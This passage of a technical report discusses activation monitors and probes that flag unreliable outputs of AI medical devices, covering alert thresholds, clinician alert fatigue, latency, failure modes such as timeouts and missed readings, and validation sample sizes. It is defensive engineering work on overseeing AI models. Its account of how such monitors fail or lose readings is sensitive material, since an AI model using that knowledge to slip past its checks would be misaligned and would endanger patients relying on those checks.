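In the earlier example, a little reviewer fatigue is enough to cancel the benefit of a lower threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the number of alerts from 875 to 1,875, and only 50 of the added alerts are real. If reviewers catch every real error at 875 alerts but miss more than about 6% of them at 1,875, they catch fewer real errors than they did at the higher threshold.

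False alarms can also lead a radiologist to overrule a correct output. If this happened after 2% of the 475 false alarms, the monitor would cause about 10 new errors a month. Counting each error as 200 minutes would raise the average burden of a false alarm from 5 minutes to 9, and the alarm threshold would rise from 2.4% to 4.3%.

The harm from delay is harder to estimate. Reviewing 875 alerts at 5 minutes each takes about 73 hours a month, during which other patients may have to wait. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* notes that delays in reading scans are more frequent during night shifts and when many patients arrive. A five-minute review may therefore harm waiting patients more during a night shift than on a quiet afternoon.

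### Measured responses to alerts in hospitals

The largest body of evidence concerns alerts that appear when a clinician prescribes medicines that may interact. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of these alerts. Override rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

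An override can be correct, for example when the clinician knows that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%, and only five measured clinical outcomes. The overall override rate is therefore a poor measure of how many patients came to harm.

Clinicians seem to accept more specific alerts more often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%) about painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break down these drugs. The acceptance rate was 60% in both 2020 and 2024, with no sign of a steady decline. It ranged from 43% in rheumatology to 96% in emergency care, so a hospital-wide average can hide large differences between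 specialties.

Clinicians may override an alert even when it is targeted. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Their most common stated reason was that they would repeat the measurement, which may be a sensible response to the alert.

It is also unclear how to tell when alert fatigue has set in. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in a measurable way, using the number of alerts as a proxy. They also cite earlier studies in which the relationship between the number of alerts and their acceptance was inconsistent. Manufacturers therefore have no established figure for how many alerts are too many.

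Alarms in intensive care are far more frequent than the bleeding monitor's alerts. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites an average of 950 to 987 alarms per patient per day, while the bleeding monitor, with 875 alerts a month, would raise about 29 a day across the whole group of hospitals. Estimates of the false alarm rate conflict. One study cited in the coping strategies paper put it at 15.3%, while *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites older research with rates from 86% to 99.5%.

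*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* measured how often nurses responded effectively, meaning that they checked the alarm and either dealt with the cause or told a doctor. The share of effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after the hospital introduced a manual on managing alarms. Nurses still silenced, ignored or responded late to more than half of the alarms.

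In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, a survey of Brazilian units, 28 of 33 nurses and 41 of 59 nursing technicians agreed that frequent false alarms reduce attention or response. The FDA and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, have attributed deaths to alarm fatigue.

Evidence from radiology is closer to the bleeding monitor's setting. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists at the remote reading service about the same detector whose false flags had lengthened reading times. Only 18.5% found its false positives acceptably infrequent, and 33.8% thought the time spent on them outweighed the benefits. In addition, 30.8% reported that frequent false positives made them second-guess their own decisions, which is relevant to the risk of overruling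 correct outputs.

The survey also suggests that correct alerts may have less effect than the cost rule assumes. Only 3.1% of the radiologists said they trusted the software when it conflicted with their first impression. If they treated a monitor's alerts the same way, many warnings about errors they had already accepted would not change their decisions. But this is self-reported trust in a detector, and none of the hospital studies measured responses to an activation monitor.

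### Setting the threshold in practice

A manufacturer can use the cost rule to find a starting threshold and then check whether reviewers can handle the number of alerts it produces. If they can't, the manufacturer can raise the threshold until they can, but it should count the errors that the monitor will then miss. With the 10,000 scans above, a limit of 875 alerts would leave 100 errors unflagged, compared with 50 if reviewers could handle 1,875.

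Improving the monitor is better than raising the threshold, because it can reduce false alarms without missing more errors. The radiologists in Del Gaizo's survey often blamed calcified tissue and image artefacts for the detector's false positives. If a monitor also raises false alarms on such scans, the developer could add correct outputs from those scans to the examples used to train or calibrate it.

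After launch, the manufacturer needs to check whether people still respond properly to alerts. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from a baseline, after allowing for other causes. For the bleeding monitor, experts could review a sample of alerts each month and record how often the radiologist corrected a wrong output and kept a correct one. If the share of appropriate responses fell from 90% to 75% and stayed there, with no change in case mix or staffing, the alerts would be a likely cause. Ray and colleagues have not yet validated this measure, so a manufacturer should treat a fall as a reason to investigate rather than proof of fatigue.

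## How fast the monitor must act and what the device does when it fires

An alert can protect a patient only if the response comes in time. The total delay has four parts:

total delay = reading + scoring + deciding + responding,

where reading means copying the activations, scoring means running the monitor's calculation, and deciding means comparing the score with the threshold. These three steps usually take milliseconds. The response can be equally fast if it is automatic, but a person may need minutes or hours. The total has to be shorter than the deadline, after which a response can no longer prevent the harm.

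### What the score costs

Reading and scoring activations adds little time because the model computes them anyway. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports timings for a linear probe that reads every layer at the last token of the prompt. In six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, reading and scoring took 0.35 to 0.69 milliseconds (ms), compared with 10 to 100 ms to process the prompt. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), three larger hallucination detectors took 1.6 to 6.7 ms per answer, while the model took 4.3 seconds to write it. The detectors' main overhead was memory, at 24 megabytes of activations per answer.

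A probe that scores every token adds a delay to each one. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source tool, made by Khatri's company, for running probes on live models. On a laptop processor, a simple calculation took 24 microseconds per reading and a small neural network took 160. Eight such networks added 1.28 ms to each token, about 2.7% of the 47 ms that the language model needed. The paper gives no timings for graphics processors, which most large models run on. Models generate tokens faster on those processors, so the probes would take up a larger share of the time.

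Copying the activations seems to add very little delay. On a 7-billion-parameter model, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found no measurable delay for a single request and 0.067% for eight at once. But the software around the probe can add less obvious delays. Khatri's tool works with vLLM, a program that serves a language model to many users, only if the developer turns off an optimisation called CUDA graphs, and turning it off may slow the model.

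The main alternative is a second language model that checks the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Google DeepMind's probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation such a checker needs. The paper also tests a cascade, in which the probe passes only the cases it is uncertain about to the second model. Sending about 8% of cases to the second model gave fewer weighted errors than either method alone, although the error bars were wide.

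The paper puts the cascade's cost at roughly 1/50 of checking everything with the second model. If all cases were equally long, sending 8% of them to the second model would cost about 1/12 as much as sending them all, so the two figures may come from different settings, or the uncertain cases may have been shorter. Patients whose cases go to the second model still have to wait for its result, even if the average cost is low. Kramár and colleagues tested only prompts, so their results don't cover stopping an answer partway through.

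Long inputs raise the cost of building a probe. Kramár and colleagues trained a simple averaging probe on short prompts, and it missed 99% of its targets in long ones. Training on long prompts fixed most of these misses but cost 22 times as much, because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory. They got similar accuracy at lower cost by changing the probe's design. A manufacturer whose device summarises long patient records could face the same choice between training on long inputs and redesigning the probe.

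*The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) puts the computation needed by methods that compare several versions of an answer at 5 to 20 times the usual amount. If the device generated the versions one after another, an answer that normally takes 4.3 seconds would take between 22 and 87 seconds.

These measurements are all for language models, but the time for scans can be roughly estimated. A Mahalanobis distance on 2,048 activations takes about 4.2 million multiplications. A processor doing a billion per second, which is slow by current standards, would need about 4 ms.

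### Four deadlines

The table compares four types of device. The judgements in the last two columns are inferences.

| Device | Deadline | Automatic response | Human response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke triage from a scan | 3.5 minutes to send a notification, for one device | In time | Too slow if a 5-minute review comes before the notification |
| Chatbot that streams its answer | 5 to 50 ms, when the next token appears | At least one token late unless the app holds text back | Too slow unless the app holds the whole answer back |
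| Automated insulin dosing | Before the pump delivers the dose | In time if scoring comes before the dose command | Too slow if the patient is asleep |
| Ventilation or surgery | Seconds to several minutes for the most urgent ventilation problems, possibly less in surgery | In time if the device has a safe state to switch to | Often too slow |

Stroke triage software looks for a blocked large artery in the brain and notifies a specialist. According to an FDA record that Innolitics summarises, Rapid LVO had to send its notification within 3.5 minutes and took 3.18. That leaves about 19 seconds, far more than an activation monitor takes. But if the device held a flagged notification for a five-minute review, the specialist would receive it after about 8 minutes.

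Innolitics also reports that a similar product, Viz.ai's ContaCT, sent notifications after an average of 7.3 minutes, 51 minutes faster than standard care. Delaying the notification for a five-minute review would lose about a tenth of that advantage, and a 50-minute wait for a reviewer would lose nearly all of it. It is therefore safer to send the notification immediately with a warning and review the scan at the same time.

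A chatbot that streams its answer has a much shorter deadline. Khatri reports that after a probe triggers a stop, vLLM produces at least one more token, and a few more under heavy load. If the chatbot is writing "Take 40 units" and 40 is the wrong dose, the number may already be on the screen. The app can avoid this by holding back the last 20 tokens, which delays the text by 0.4 seconds at 20 ms per token. This works only if the probe's score rises within those 20 tokens. Holding back a whole 300-token answer would delay it by 6 seconds, which most patients could probably accept, but a pharmacist's review could take hours.

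The Omnipod 5 insulin pump, which doses automatically using a glucose sensor, switches to a limited mode if it receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, according to Innolitics. In that mode it delivers no more than the preset background dose. The 20-minute limit applies to missing data and does not show that a monitor could take that long to catch a wrong dose. Nobody can remove insulin after the pump has delivered it, so a monitor would have to score each dose command before the pump receives it. If an app instead tells a patient how much insulin to inject that evening, a nurse may have hours to check the dose.

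A monitor on a ventilator may have only seconds to act. Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2*, an online copy of guidance to the alarm standard IEC 60601-1-8, groups problems by how soon they cause injury. Sustained high airway pressure and extreme lack of oxygen can injure or kill within seconds to several minutes. Mild lack of oxygen takes at least several minutes to cause injury, and the failure of a pump that supplies maintenance fluids takes many minutes to hours. According to the guidance, some hazards develop too quickly for any operator to respond, which makes automatic protection "highly desirable, if not essential".

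The guidance's examples do not include surgical robots. An instrument moving at 20 millimetres per second, for example, travels 10 millimetres in half a second, probably before a surgeon could read a warning and react. The robot would have to stop automatically, and its manufacturer would have to show that stopping the instrument inside the patient is safe.

### Possible responses and their hazards

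Withholding the output is suitable when waiting is safe. A chatbot can replace a doubtful answer about a drug interaction with advice to call a pharmacist. But withholding a correct stroke notification delays treatment, and blocking a command to an insulin pump interrupts the dose. A clinician may also mistake a missing result for a normal one, so the screen should show that the device has no result.

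Showing the output with a warning avoids this delay, but as with any alert about an individual case, a clinician may overrule a flagged result that is correct or trust unflagged results too much. A warning also gives less protection to a patient who cannot check the answer and may follow it anyway.

A device that controls treatment usually cannot simply stop, so it needs a simpler validated rule to fall back on. The FDA's *Product Classification* describes one candidate, a controller that pauses and restarts insulin at set glucose thresholds. But if a faulty sensor caused the original error, this rule would use the same wrong readings. A long pause in insulin can also cause dangerously high blood sugar. A preset background dose does not depend on the sensor, but it does not adjust to meals or exercise.

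The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) is non-binding guidance on devices that measure a patient and adjust treatment automatically. It makes no specific recommendations for machine learning, so applying it to an activation monitor is an inference. In one of its examples, a device that loses its sensor keeps delivering a drug at a preset rate and notifies the user. The FDA recommends showing why the mode changed, how much drug the patient has received and how to fix the problem.

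Returning to automatic control can be hazardous too. If a nurse gave a dose by hand while automatic control was off and the device has no record of it, the patient could receive too much. The FDA therefore recommends that the device prompt the user to enter any such doses before automatic delivery resumes.

False alarms make such switches more frequent. A controller that adjusts the dose every 5 minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, the device would fall back about three times a day. Users could then lose track of which mode is active, a hazard the FDA calls mode confusion.

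Handing control to a person adds reaction time. The FDA recommends that manufacturers consider this time, the user's access to the controls, and the training needed to respond safely. The person may also have lost track of the patient's condition. For example, if a device keeps raising a drug dose to hold blood pressure steady, the usual blood pressure alarm may not sound, and a nurse who takes over may find a sicker patient than the readings suggested. The device should continue a safe treatment until the nurse has taken control.

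Only logging the score causes no clinical delay, but it cannot help the current patient, and the log can have gaps. Khatri tested a deliberately slow probe that needed 100 ms per reading, about twice the time the model took per token. The monitoring tool lost about half the readings when it dropped some to keep up, and the model produced text at less than half its normal speed when the tool kept them all. A manufacturer that plans to study the log should therefore record how many readings are missing.

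### When the monitor fails or times out

A monitor can also crash or take too long. If it does, a fail-open device continues as if there had been no alert, while a fail-closed device stops the output. Khatri's tool lets developers set a time limit and choose either behavior.

How a device should handle an unchecked output depends on how much harm a missing output would cause. A stroke notification should normally go out with a label such as "reliability not checked", whereas a chatbot should withhold an unchecked insulin dose. For a ventilator, neither continuing unchecked nor stopping is safe enough, so the device should switch to a validated fallback mode.

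After five consecutive timeouts or errors, Khatri's tool logs a warning and stops applying the time limit. As the paper describes it, the tool then waits for the probe however long it takes. This could be dangerous in a time-critical device, so the manufacturer would need to make the device switch to its fallback mode instead. On vLLM, waiting for one patient's probe also stalls every other request in the same batch, so one failure can delay results for several patients.

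A monitor that reads the wrong numbers is harder to notice because it still returns a score. In some models on vLLM, the obvious place to read the activations holds only part of the values the probe needs. Khatri's tool adds the missing part and raises an error if the format is unfamiliar. A manufacturer could also run a stored test input each time the device starts and compare the activations with those saved from an earlier run of the same input.

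US rules for automated insulin controllers require evidence that safe therapy continues when communication with connected devices is interrupted, according to the text that Innolitics reproduces. This requirement could cover a monitor running on a connected phone or server, although it does not mention monitors. The risk remains after clearance, and MobiHealthNews quotes an FDA warning that lost communication can still lead to incorrect insulin delivery.

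### When IEC 60601-1-8 applies

IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), the current edition of IEC 60601-1-8, sets requirements for alarm systems in medical electrical equipment such as ventilators and infusion pumps. It does not specify which devices need alarms or what should trigger them, according to the scope summary in BSI's *Medical electrical equipment*. The FDA's closed-loop guidance cites the standard and treats an alert as an alarm condition if the manufacturer intends it to control risk. A case alert that prompts a nurse to take over a ventilator would therefore fall under the standard.

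The standard probably doesn't cover a chatbot on a patient's phone or triage software on an ordinary hospital computer, though their manufacturers can still use its principles. Other products are harder to classify. Medtronic's low-glucose algorithm is software with no user interface, and a pump or an app displays its alarms, according to the FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026). If a monitor's alert appeared on the pump, the standard would probably apply to that alert even if the software ran elsewhere.

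Where the standard applies, the manufacturer sets each alarm's priority by how severe the harm could be and how quickly it could occur. The guidance that Har-El reproduces also recommends considering the alarm's sensitivity and specificity and choosing the lowest priority that the risk analysis allows. High priority is for problems that need a response within seconds to a couple of minutes. If a ventilator has already switched to a safe fallback mode, the monitor's alert may need only low priority, while a separate alarm for dangerous airway pressure remains high priority.

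The standard also has a clause on disclosing alarm system delays, which matters when an alert travels over a hospital network to a doctor's phone. Its latest amendment (IEC, 2020) distinguishes systems that guarantee delivery of an alarm from those that only pass on information. A manufacturer should not rely on an information-only system if a late alert could injure the patient.

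## Who reads the alerts and what they can do with them

A timely alert protects a patient only if its reader can check the device's output and act on what they find. The reader may be the treating clinician, the patient, a hospital's AI team, the manufacturer's safety staff or another AI system. These readers have different information and different powers, and none can tell what went wrong from the score alone.

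### Why a score is not an explanation

In the earlier example with two activations, one head CT scan scored 16, above the threshold of 6. A metal clip, a new scanner, a rare tumour or a software fault that corrupts the image could each produce that score. The developer can calculate that the second activation accounts for the whole score, but that activation doesn't correspond to a named clinical feature. A real layer may have 2,048 activations, and their contributions are hard to separate because many rise and fall together.

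Probes have the same limitation. Someone reading a probe score of 0.82 can't tell from it whether the answer shown to the patient contains a wrong dose, an invented side effect or no error at all.

The draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) distinguishes explainability (the mechanisms behind an output) from interpretability (what the output means for its purpose). A raw score provides neither, but a manufacturer can make it more interpretable by stating how often such alerts are right. At the lower threshold in the bleeding example, 24% of alerts pointed to a wrong output, so the device could state that about one alert in four is correct. The draft lists failure to explain the probability of error among the risks of AI devices.

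Explaining what caused an alert is harder. The device could run separate checks for metal, patient movement or an unusual slice thickness and display any that failed. The explanation would then come from those checks rather than from the activation score.

### Clinicians and patients

Of the people who see an alert, a radiologist is usually best able to check the scan result. Within minutes, they can open the original images, compare them with older ones and find out why the patient came in. They cannot check the monitor's score, but they don't need to, because they can treat the alert as a reason to read the scan again without relying on the device. They remain responsible for the report they sign, whether or not an alert appeared.

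An emergency doctor who gets an alert about a head scan at night may not recognise a subtle bleed, so the hospital may need to route the alert to a remote radiologist. According to Hall Render, the FDA asks in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices how a risk assessment should treat tools for generalists rather than specialists. It also mentions measurements and laboratory tests, where users may have no independent way to judge an output. A doctor cannot tell from a potassium value that software miscalculated it, so the useful response to an alert is to repeat the test.

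A patient at home sees the alert immediately but often has nobody nearby who can judge the advice. The patient can, however, check the input. If a probe in the diabetes app gives a high score just after the patient speaks a glucose reading, the app can display "I recorded 180. Please type the number on your meter." The patient can do that in seconds, whereas a message that the reading has an 82% risk of error would only worry them. When the alert concerns a question about two medicines, the patient has nothing similar to check, so it is safer for the app to withhold its answer.

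Adding "talk to your doctor" to a doubtful dose recommendation is a weak response to an alert. Hall Render reports the FDA's view that such a disclaimer may not make an output less directive. Sending every flagged patient to hospital would cause a different harm. If 1% of a chatbot's answers were wrong and its monitor performed like the bleeding monitor, 495 of every 575 flagged patients would go to an emergency department even though the chatbot's answer was correct.

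According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering whether patient-facing functions carry more risk because patients may be less able to assess an output's reliability. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and healthcare systems, opposes a general presumption that they do. The Chamber wants the FDA to consider how an output leads to action, including the qualifications of any human reviewer and the urgency of the decision. It contrasts a tool that prepares information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication.

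Both positions lead to much the same conclusion about activation monitors. An alert that only the patient reads gives little protection when the patient is about to inject a dose. If a clinician will review the output next week, the alert can go to them.

### Teams that see many alerts

A hospital's AI or informatics team can find patterns that no individual clinician would notice. Suppose that 30 of a week's 40 alerts come from one scanner whose software changed on Monday. Twenty radiologists who each saw two alerts might dismiss them, but a team with the whole list could quickly identify the scanner. It could then stop sending that scanner's images to the device, warn the radiologists and call the manufacturer. The team is responsible for how the hospital installs and uses the device, but without access to the activations, it may never learn what about the new images caused the alerts.

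The manufacturer's safety staff can investigate what caused an alert. They can retrieve stored activations, compare hospitals and software versions, and rerun scans through an older version of the network. The IMDRF draft recommends planning how to tell whether a problem comes from the AI model or from the rest of the device's software. An investigation may take days or weeks, but it can lead to a correction for every hospital that uses the device.

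The safety staff often do not know the outcome of a case. They may know that a scan scored 16 and that the device's output was "no bleeding", but not what the radiologist reported or what the next day's scan showed. Without that information from the hospital, they cannot tell a real alert from a false one.

### Two alerts for the same scan

Suppose the bleeding detector returns "no bleeding" for a scan that is unlike its training data. One possible alert would be:

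> Warning: anomaly detected. Feature distance 16.2 (threshold 6.0). Result may be unreliable. Use clinical judgement.

This text has a dangerous ambiguity, because a radiologist could take "anomaly" to mean an abnormality in the patient's brain. The distance has no clinical unit, and the last sentence asks for something the radiologist was going to do anyway. A better version would be:

> Do not rely on the "no bleeding" result. This scan differs from those used to develop the software. This alert does not mean a bleed is present. Review all images before reporting. In testing, about 1 in 4 of these alerts came with a wrong result.

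From the second text, the reader learns which result is affected, the reason as far as the monitor supports one, and what specific action to take. The manufacturer would have to measure the "1 in 4" in the last sentence for alerts on "no bleeding" results, since the figure for "bleeding" results may be quite different. The distance can go in the log, where an engineer can use it.

A usability test can show whether the difference matters. The IMDRF draft recommends testing whether users understand outputs, recognise the device's limitations and make effective decisions, and refers manufacturers to IEC 62366-1, the standard for usability engineering. To compare these texts, a manufacturer could randomly assign 15 radiologists to each version and give all 30 the same 60 scans. Twelve scans would carry an alert, and the device's result would be wrong on six of those. It would also be wrong on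 six scans without an alert.

Observers would record whether each radiologist opened all the images, corrected the wrong results and kept the correct ones, and how long the radiologist took. They would then ask each radiologist what the alert meant. If several people in the first group answered that the software had found something in the brain, the manufacturer should reject that text, even if the group said they liked it. The six silent errors would show whether either version made radiologists trust unflagged results too much.

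Such a test can miss problems. If 10% of users misread an alert, a group of 15 has a 79% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of 30 has a 96% chance. Participants may also be more careful when they know someone is watching than they would be on an ordinary night shift. Silent testing, another strategy the draft describes, can't show how clinicians react to an alert because it hides the outputs from them.

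### How clinicians respond to AI confidence and to silence

Experiments with other AI tools show that the way a probability is displayed affects how much it helps users. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl et al., 2020), 302 clinicians and other raters diagnosed images of skin lesions with and without AI support. Showing a probability for each possible diagnosis raised the share of correct answers from 63.6% to 77.0%, but showing a single probability of malignancy brought no comparable gain. A monitor's score is also a single number, although it concerns reliability rather than disease.

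Clinicians may also be poor at combining a displayed probability with their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists an AI model's probabilities for chest X-rays. The radiologists gave these too little weight compared with their own reading, and did not account for how often the two readings overlapped. Clinicians could make the same mistake with an activation monitor, whose score comes from the network it checks. If the device reports "no bleeding" and the monitor raises no alert, a radiologist may count this as two independent opinions.

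Over-reliance is easiest to see when the AI is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 46%.

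Explanations may not prevent clinicians from being misled by a faulty model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. Predictions from a standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 when the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. With the same kind of explanation, the loss was still 9.1 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

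*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi et al., 2004) comes closest to testing what happens when a monitor raises no alert. It studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, using test cases chosen to include many cancers the software had missed. Readers who saw the software's output detected about 21% of the cancers it had left unmarked, while a separate group without the software detected about 46%. The readers with the software seem to have treated the lack of a mark as evidence that the area was normal.

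Some extra trust in an unflagged result is reasonable. In the example of 10,000 scans with 500 errors, the monitor flags 400 of the errors. Of the 9,125 unflagged scans, 100 have wrong results, so the chance of error on an unflagged scan is 1.1%, compared with 5% overall. However, radiologists may stop looking for those 100 errors.

Suppose radiologists catch 90% of the device's errors unaided, so 50 errors a month get past them without a monitor. If they catch every flagged error and still catch 90% of the unflagged ones, only 10 get through. If the lack of an alert makes them catch only half of the unflagged errors, 50 get through, the same number as without a monitor. If their catch rate on unflagged errors fell in the same proportion as in the mammography study, from 90% to 41%, 59 would get through. None of these experiments tested an activation monitor, so the size of the effect is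 unknown, and a manufacturer should measure it before claiming a benefit.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of one's own knowledge, may also grow with use. The IMDRF draft warns that such risks may not be detectable in testing or early use, and that users may lose clinical knowledge over time. A radiologist who has relied on the device for five years may be less able to check a flagged scan.

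### The dispute over responsibility

The IMDRF draft assigns legal responsibility for monitoring after sale to the manufacturer, but notes that manufacturers may depend on hospitals and other sites for some of this work, including collecting much of the data. It advises manufacturers to consider how to share responsibilities and explain them to users, but doesn't specify how to divide them. The draft states that it is neither regulation nor guidance, so it cannot oblige a hospital to respond to alerts.

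The American Hospital Association warns that small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff and technical resources to manage complex AI systems. Its comments apparently respond to the FDA's 30 September 2025 request for input on measuring how AI devices perform in use, which is described in Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices*. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the association wants the strictest monitoring for higher-risk devices and lighter duties for the rest. It also suggests that federal agencies work together on training, technical assistance and possible funding.

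Tiers would help a hospital with many low-risk tools. They would not help a rural hospital whose only AI device looks for bleeding in the brain, because that device would probably be in the top tier wherever it was installed. Technical assistance would be more useful to that hospital.

A small hospital that performs 300 head scans a month would receive roughly 26 alerts a month if its monitor behaved like the one above. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take a little over two hours, which a radiologist could probably fit in. Finding patterns in the alerts would be harder. Only about 12 would be real, too few to show whether one scanner or patient group is causing trouble, and the hospital may have nobody trained to look.

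It would therefore make sense for the hospital's clinicians to answer case alerts and for the manufacturer to analyse them across sites. The hospital would have to send the manufacturer the final diagnosis for flagged scans and for a sample of unflagged ones. The contract should name the person who receives alerts at night and state what happens if nobody responds. This division is an inference from what each party can see, not a rule. One weakness is that the manufacturer would be judging its own product, and the hospital would have little means of checking the manufacturer's conclusions.

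The FDA has not decided the matter either. According to Arnold & Porter, the discussion paper considers monitoring roles for groups including manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and standards bodies. RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that some of the FDA's ideas for controlling devices after sale may need new legal authority. The EU's AI Act has an article on human oversight.

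### AI systems as alert readers

The FDA's question about supervisory agents raises the possibility of software reading the alerts. An agent might receive the monitor's score, open the scan and the patient's record, and decide whether to involve a person. It could do this within seconds for every case, at any hour, without the fatigue that false alarms cause in people. A small hospital without an AI team may have no other way to examine all its alerts.

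Innolitics, which sells such services and supports the idea, describes how a language model could take over much of the checking. Experts would label 1,000 reports rather than 10,000, and the developer would use those labelled reports to train a model to judge the rest. Engineers and radiologists would then audit the model's judgements, with a target acceptance rate above 95%, and a second model would check the first.

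That target would not be enough. If only 1% of a device's outputs are wrong, a judge that approved every output would be right 99% of the time and pass the audit without finding any errors. The manufacturer would also need to measure the judge's sensitivity on known errors.

A second model may also make the same mistakes as the first. In the Stanford study of bleeding detection, all five checking networks agreed with the device on 23% of its errors. Two language models trained on much of the same text could similarly share errors. Innolitics quotes the FDA as applying its independence expectations even when a language model serves as the expert judging test results. Those expectations concern testing before sale, but the same reasoning applies to a model supervising a device in use.

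The manufacturer or hospital that deploys an agent to read alerts is still accountable for a missed bleed, because the agent cannot be, and it may find it harder to reconstruct why the agent dismissed an alert. Lenz describes the FDA's concern that as a function becomes more autonomous, oversight decreases and wrong outputs become more likely to cause harm.

The outcome depends heavily on how much authority the agent has. In the bleeding example, the monitor raises 875 alerts a month, 400 of them real. Suppose an AI agent dismisses 80% of the false alarms and 5% of the real alerts. The radiologists would receive 475 alerts, and 80% of them would be real instead of 46%. They would avoid checking 380 correct outputs, which saves 1,900 minutes at five minutes each. But they would miss 20 real alerts, and at the earlier figure of 200 minutes lost per missed error, they would lose 4,000 minutes.

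The agent would break even only if it dismissed no more than 9 of the 400 real alerts, or about 2%. A manufacturer that cannot prove such a low rate could let the agent sort the alerts by urgency without dismissing any. Radiologists would still have to review all 875 alerts, but they would see the most likely errors first.

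## Validating the monitor before the device is sold

Validation means showing that the monitor does what the manufacturer claims when its intended users operate it. The manufacturer first states the claim and fixes the monitor's settings. It then tests the monitor at hospitals and on scanners that were not used in development, runs it silently in clinical use, and finally tests the device, monitor and user together.

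No known rule prescribes this order for activation monitors. The order follows from general recommendations, especially the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency aims to finalise that draft within 12 months.

### Stating the claim and fixing the settings

A claim that the monitor "detects unreliable outputs" is too vague to test. A testable claim for the bleeding detector might be: "On adult head CT scans from four named scanner models, the monitor flags at least 75% of wrong results and at most 6% of correct ones, and a radiologist rereads every flagged scan."

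The right minimum depends on the device. The IMDRF draft lists the severity of the condition, whether a later step can catch errors, and whether treatment follows automatically. The minimum can therefore be lower for a monitor on a scan that a radiologist will read anyway than for one on an insulin pump.

The manufacturer then fixes the layer, score, threshold and software version before anyone opens the test data. The FDA draft recommends finalising the study protocol and statistical plan beforehand and not adjusting the model based on the results. If the monitor fails, the manufacturer can change it, but the next test needs new cases.

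The draft also recommends keeping test data away from developers and generally taking it from sites not used in development. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. For a monitor, development includes computing the mean and covariance, fitting the probe and choosing the threshold. If a scanner's data contributed to the mean, other scans from it will tend to fall close to that mean, so testing on them is weak evidence of how the monitor will perform on new scanners.

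### How many errors the test needs

Only wrong outputs provide information about sensitivity, so the manufacturer has to collect enough device errors. The usual approximation is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where n is the number of errors, p is the expected sensitivity and d is the acceptable margin on either side. The factor 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 points, n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246.

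At a 5% error rate, experts would have to adjudicate about 4,900 randomly chosen cases to find 246 errors. If three radiologists each spent five minutes on every scan, that would take about 1,230 hours. At a 1% error rate, they would need 24,600 cases and 6,150 hours.

Even 246 errors may be too few to support the claim. The FDA draft recommends comparing a confidence limit, not just the estimate, with a performance goal set in advance. With 246 errors and a true sensitivity of 80%, the lower limit would exceed 75% only about half the time. The manufacturer would need about 560 errors to raise that chance to 80%.

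| Aim | Errors needed | Random cases at a 5% error rate | Random cases at a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate 80% sensitivity to within 5 points | 246 | 4,900 | 24,600 |
| Show at least 75%, with an 80% chance of success | 560 | 11,200 | 56,000 |
| Estimate to within 10 points in a subgroup with 10% of cases | 62 | 12,400 | 62,000 |
| Estimate to within 5 points in the same subgroup | 246 | 49,200 | 246,000 |

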